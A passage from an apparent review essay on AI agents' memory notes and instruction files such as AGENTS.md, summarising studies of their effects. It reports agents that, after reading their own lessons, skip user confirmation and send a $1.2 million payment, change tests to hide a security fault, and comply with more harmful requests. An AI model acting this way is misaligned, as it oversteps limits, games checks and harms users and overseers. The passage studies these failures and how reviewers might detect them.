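Some of this improvement came from learning to operate the agent software. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the software and 31 with a simpler set-up that had no coding tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52 with the software, so it had also become better at the puzzles. The guidance started as readable text, but some of its effect was now in Qwen's weights, with no corresponding note in the folder.

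Most of these runs used small models on the easiest set of puzzles, and Lenton and colleagues expect that stronger models may need less guidance. The researchers work at Unify, which builds agent systems but didn't make any of the three that performed poorly.

Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes a more direct test of the skill of using notes. Engram works on AI memory and training, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the two work well together. Its researchers gave a model an optimised prompt and a fixed set of notes written by other models, then trained only the weights. They rewarded correct answers and penalised cost.

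Engram tested this on documents from a fictional law firm, data from a fictional office-supplies business, and its own workspace. In an example from the post, a new engineer asks which set-up instructions to follow. The agent learns from its notes that one document is out of date, then checks the details in the current one before answering. To do this well, it has to know which note to read and when the note isn't enough.

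Training raised the models' accuracy on unseen questions by 7 to 20 percentage points. The comparison agent had the same notes and prompt, so the gain came from the weights. The trained models also beat frontier models that had the same notes. According to Engram, the training cost about 5–30% as much as building a good set of notes.

The training and test questions concerned the same files, so the models may have learned facts about each workspace as well as how to use notes. But a trained model still beat an untrained one after edits to the notes totalling 23 million tokens. Engram takes this as evidence that the model learned general strategies instead of memorising the notes. The two agents' folders contain the same notes, so comparing them would not explain why one agent answered more questions correctly.

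## What a person can learn by reading a large store

Most of the stores in these experiments came from laboratory runs that lasted hours or days. Software projects keep instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, for coding agents, and these files are the nearest thing to a large sample of stores in everyday use. Developers write and maintain most of them, so they are only indirect evidence about lessons that agents write for themselves. But they show what happens to a readable store when people have to keep it up to date.

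### Two thousand instruction files

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public GitHub projects. The median length was 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and 336 for Codex. A person can read a file of that size in about two minutes.

The researchers measured difficulty with the Flesch formula, which gives higher scores to easier texts:

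$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.75 syllables per word scores about 44, which is college-level reading. The median score was 42 for Claude Code, 44 for Copilot and 51 for Codex.

These scores were a poor guide. One inspector rated 100 files as easy, normal or hard without seeing the scores, and the ratings barely agreed with them (a rank correlation of 0.19). Lists of commands scored as easy because the formula treats a command as a short word. Dense descriptions of a system's design scored as hard, although those files often gave the fullest picture of the project.

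How well people agree about a file's contents may be more revealing. Two inspectors used agreed definitions to sort the contents of 332 files into 16 subjects, and they disagreed on 438 of 2,227 labels. Naming a file's subjects is much easier than predicting what an agent will do with the text.

Testing came up in 75.9% of the files, coding details in 70.8% and the system's architecture in 68.1%. Only 14.8% covered security, and only 14.5% covered performance. A reader of a typical file would learn how to run the tests but not which security mistakes the agent should avoid.

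The files also tend to grow. Developers had changed 67% of the Claude Code files more than once, typically about a day after the previous change. The median change added 57 words and deleted fewer than 15. At that rate, a typical file would double in length after about a dozen changes. Of 100 sampled changes that the researchers read themselves, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and at most 19 removed any.

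Osmani (2026), in *Audit your Agent files*, describes the same habit from a developer's perspective. People add a rule each time the agent makes a mistake, so the file grows past the recommended 200 lines and the agent follows it less well. They are also afraid to delete anything because they can't tell which rules still matter.

### Do the files help?

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent software and model on real programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test based on popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked without a file, with a file a model had written after exploring the project, and, on the new tasks, with the developers' file. The table shows the average change compared with no file.

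| Tasks and file | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, written by a model | −0.5 points | +2.5 | +20% |
| New tasks, written by a model | −2.0 points | +3.9 | +23% |
| New tasks, written by developers | +2.4 points | +3.3 | +19% |

None of the three changes in success rate is statistically significant. The difference between files written by developers and files written by models is significant (p = 0.038), but it amounts to only about 24 of 552 runs. Stronger models did not consistently write better files.

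The agents followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. A person who read the file could have predicted much of what the agent would do, but not whether it would solve more tasks.

A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though it could have missed an effect as large as 10 to 15 points. Giving the agent only selected parts of the context file did reduce unnecessary test runs.

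These tests show that a clear, accurate file can waste money even when the agent follows it. But the model-written files came from reading code rather than attempting tasks, so the results don't mean that lessons from experience are useless.

### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

A store is harder to review when every lesson looks sensible but the store makes the agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without its strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers did not run a control with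 other text of the same length, so the strategies' content may not explain the whole change.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history showed past actions and how well they had been received, followed by a new request. Seven models chose an action that resembled past successes but harmed the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases, and never did so without the histories. In one case, a medical agent whose history showed that reassurance had worked well told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

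A reviewer could probably have predicted that failure, because the researchers had built the pattern into the history. A longer simulation was less predictable. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B served 100 rounds of customers, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A reviewer might have spotted that refund in the log, but would have had little reason to expect one entry to change the agent's policy.

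Zhao and colleagues found that ReasoningBank's lessons from harmless tasks made agents less safe. They also tested AWM's routines on seven models. The agents built their routines from 812 harmless web tasks or 269 harmless chores in a simulated home, then received harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the agents acted unsafely, before and after getting the routines.

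| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 57 → 64 | 21 → 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 35 → 38 | 30 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 40 → 43 | 25 → 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 46 → 51 | 25 → 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 52 → 54 | 20 → 28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56 → 58 | 20 → 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 57 → 58 | 16 → 21 |

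Some of the increases are small, but all 21 go in the same direction.

Reading the lessons gives a person almost no warning of the unsafe actions an agent may use them to support. One ReasoningBank lesson from the household tests was to identify and activate key components, such as lighting, because this can make it easier to see. When asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited this lesson as a reason to light the candle first, and planned to do both. Another lesson was that following a sequence of steps leads to success, and the agent cited it in its plan to open a cabinet and break a window.

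Zhao and colleagues paid three people to review cases in which an agent had behaved safely without lessons and unsafely with them. For GPT-4o in the household tests, the reviewers attributed 53% of the cases to lessons about actions that are dangerous in some settings, 21% to general routines, and 26% to lessons that mainly helped the agent write its plan in the right format. Part of the apparent loss of safety was therefore a gain in competence, since without lessons the agent may have failed to carry out the requests in that last group rather than refused them. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, so their judgments don't show that they could have predicted the outcome.

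A reviewer who reads lessons one at a time can miss their combined effect. Agents that retrieved seven or nine household lessons behaved less safely than agents that retrieved one or three, although each lesson was harmless on its own. The reviewer might do better to look for missing kinds of advice, since these stores had plenty on finishing a task but hardly any on when to refuse one.

### Notes that outlive their occasion

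Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, come closest to testing whether a note's text predicts what the agent will do. They gave Claude models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that there was no need to check. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it was given one of 200 high-stakes tasks in which it should consult the user first. The table shows how often it acted without asking.

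| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one of its notes that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", although the user had only been talking about deleting some benchmark results. In all ten trials with this note, the agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account, whereas it raised the problem every time without the note.

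A careful reviewer would object to that note. Liang and colleagues had a model rate the scope of 599 notes on a five-point scale, and it rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. But the ratings did not consistently predict behaviour. The agent acted unsafely 79.1% of the time with notes in the narrower part of the scale and 86.0% with the broadest. These figures are probably for Sonnet 4.6, since no other model's average is close. Narrowing the wording would therefore have prevented little of the harm.

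The behaviour also depends on which model reads the notes, so a person cannot predict it from the text alone. All five models wrote notes that were too broad to a similar degree, but Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 16 times as often as Fable 5.

In another experiment, agents repaired outdated tests for code that was correct and that they could not edit. They wrote in their notes that when a test conflicted with the code, the test should be changed, which was right for those cases. The researchers then reversed the situation, so that the tests were right and the code had a fault, such as giving unknown users an administrator's rights. Sonnet 5 hid the fault by changing the test in 82% of cases with its notes, 3% without memory and 1% with the full transcripts. The transcripts included the reason for each repair, but the notes reduced the repairs to a general rule. An experienced programmer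 might well have questioned such a rule, because tests are meant to catch faulty code.

The content of the notes clearly mattered. After a user had asked for kindness, Opus 4.7 missed 21.8% of the errors in the user's mathematics, up from 15.6%. After a user had asked for strict criticism, it reported flaws in 60.5% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Meaningless symbols sometimes worked as well as lessons in other experiments, but they could not have produced these opposite effects.

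Liang and colleagues chose every later task to fall outside the situation the note came from and loaded the note automatically each time. So their results show that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

### The missing test of human reviewers

No published study appears to have tested whether people, or models acting as monitors, can find the harmful lessons in a store or predict an agent's behaviour from it. Liang and colleagues used models to rate the notes, and Zhao and colleagues had annotators explain failures that had already happened.

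In at least one case, a person found and fixed a bad lesson. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that had to read lists spread over several pages. Many separate runs had produced the same lesson, to keep loading pages until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. The researchers reworded the lesson to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty, and the score on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0. Anyone with the software's documentation could have found the mistake, but the lesson looked trustworthy because so many runs had produced it. The researchers noticed it because the agent had failed a task it could do without memory.

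A reader can't detect some errors from the store alone. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal assistants had saved from earlier conversations. When the assistants stored a proposal that the user had never accepted, they recorded it as a confirmed fact 86% to 100% of the time. A reviewer would need the original conversation to find the mistake, which is one reason to link each lesson to its source.

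An experiment could measure how much reading helps. Researchers would build stores of, say, 50 and 500 lessons and identify the harmful ones by removing lessons and rerunning the agent. Reviewers would first see a set of new tasks and estimate how likely the agent was to act unsafely on each. They would then read the store and estimate again. Some would see only the lessons, while others would also have the source runs or the history of edits. If $b_i$ is a reviewer's first estimate for task $i$, $q_i$ is the second, and $o_i$ is the share of runs in which the agent with the store really acts unsafely, the value of reading is

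$$V = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (q_i - o_i)^2}{\sum_i (b_i - o_i)^2}$$

$V$ is 1 if the second set of estimates is perfect, 0 if reading made no difference, and negative if it misled the reviewers. The first estimates are needed because an expert who knows the model may predict its behaviour well without reading the store. The same test would work for a monitoring model. Liang and colleagues' 599 notes and their tasks could supply much of the material for a first version of the test.

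The reviewers would also mark the lessons they thought harmful. False alarms matter a great deal. Suppose 5 of 500 lessons are harmful, and a reviewer catches 4 of them but also flags 10% of the others. Someone would then have to test about 54 lessons to find the 4 harmful ones.

### Making a store easier to check

Size limits let a person read a store in one sitting. They may also reduce risk, since agents that retrieved fewer lessons behaved more safely in Zhao and colleagues' tests. But a short store can still be dangerous, as Sonnet 4.6's note about confirmation shows. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the length of an instruction file had no significant effect on success.

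Version history lets people review a store one change at a time. A typical change of 57 words takes less than half a minute to read, and the reviewer may still remember what prompted it. History is more useful when someone also tests the agent regularly, because the test results help reviewers decide which changes to examine. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, testing after every tenth round narrowed the search for the cause to ten rounds of records.

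Developers seem to use deletion less than any other aid. Osmani cites official advice to delete instruction files every couple of months and rebuild only what matters, but says many developers fear that this will make the agent worse. A developer who saves a copy first can remove a rule, run a fixed set of tasks, and restore the rule if the results decline.

*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that people must be able to see, correct and delete what an agent remembers about them, even after the agent has turned it into a skill or a developer has trained it into the weights. After harm has occurred, an automated search can help find the cause. *MemAudit* (2026) describes one that looks for a small set of entries whose removal stops the harmful behaviour, though it was designed for entries planted by an attacker.

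Osmani runs Claude's built-in check of his configuration every few weeks and reviews the agent's memory separately. Regular reviews like these can catch outdated commands, duplicates and rules that are obviously too broad. Anthropic's dreaming process automates some of this work. Neither regular reviews nor dreaming will reliably catch a lesson that is true in the setting where the agent learned it but harmful when applied elsewhere.

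Finding out whether a lesson holds more widely requires testing it on tasks unlike the one it came from. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares the agent with and without each lesson on four groups of test cases before adding the lesson to the store. Some lessons that helped on their original task did harm on others, and stating more precisely when they applied fixed some of them. Shao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, instructing the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently. This raised SE-Agent's refusal rate for harmful requests from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its 99.4% rate with no memory.
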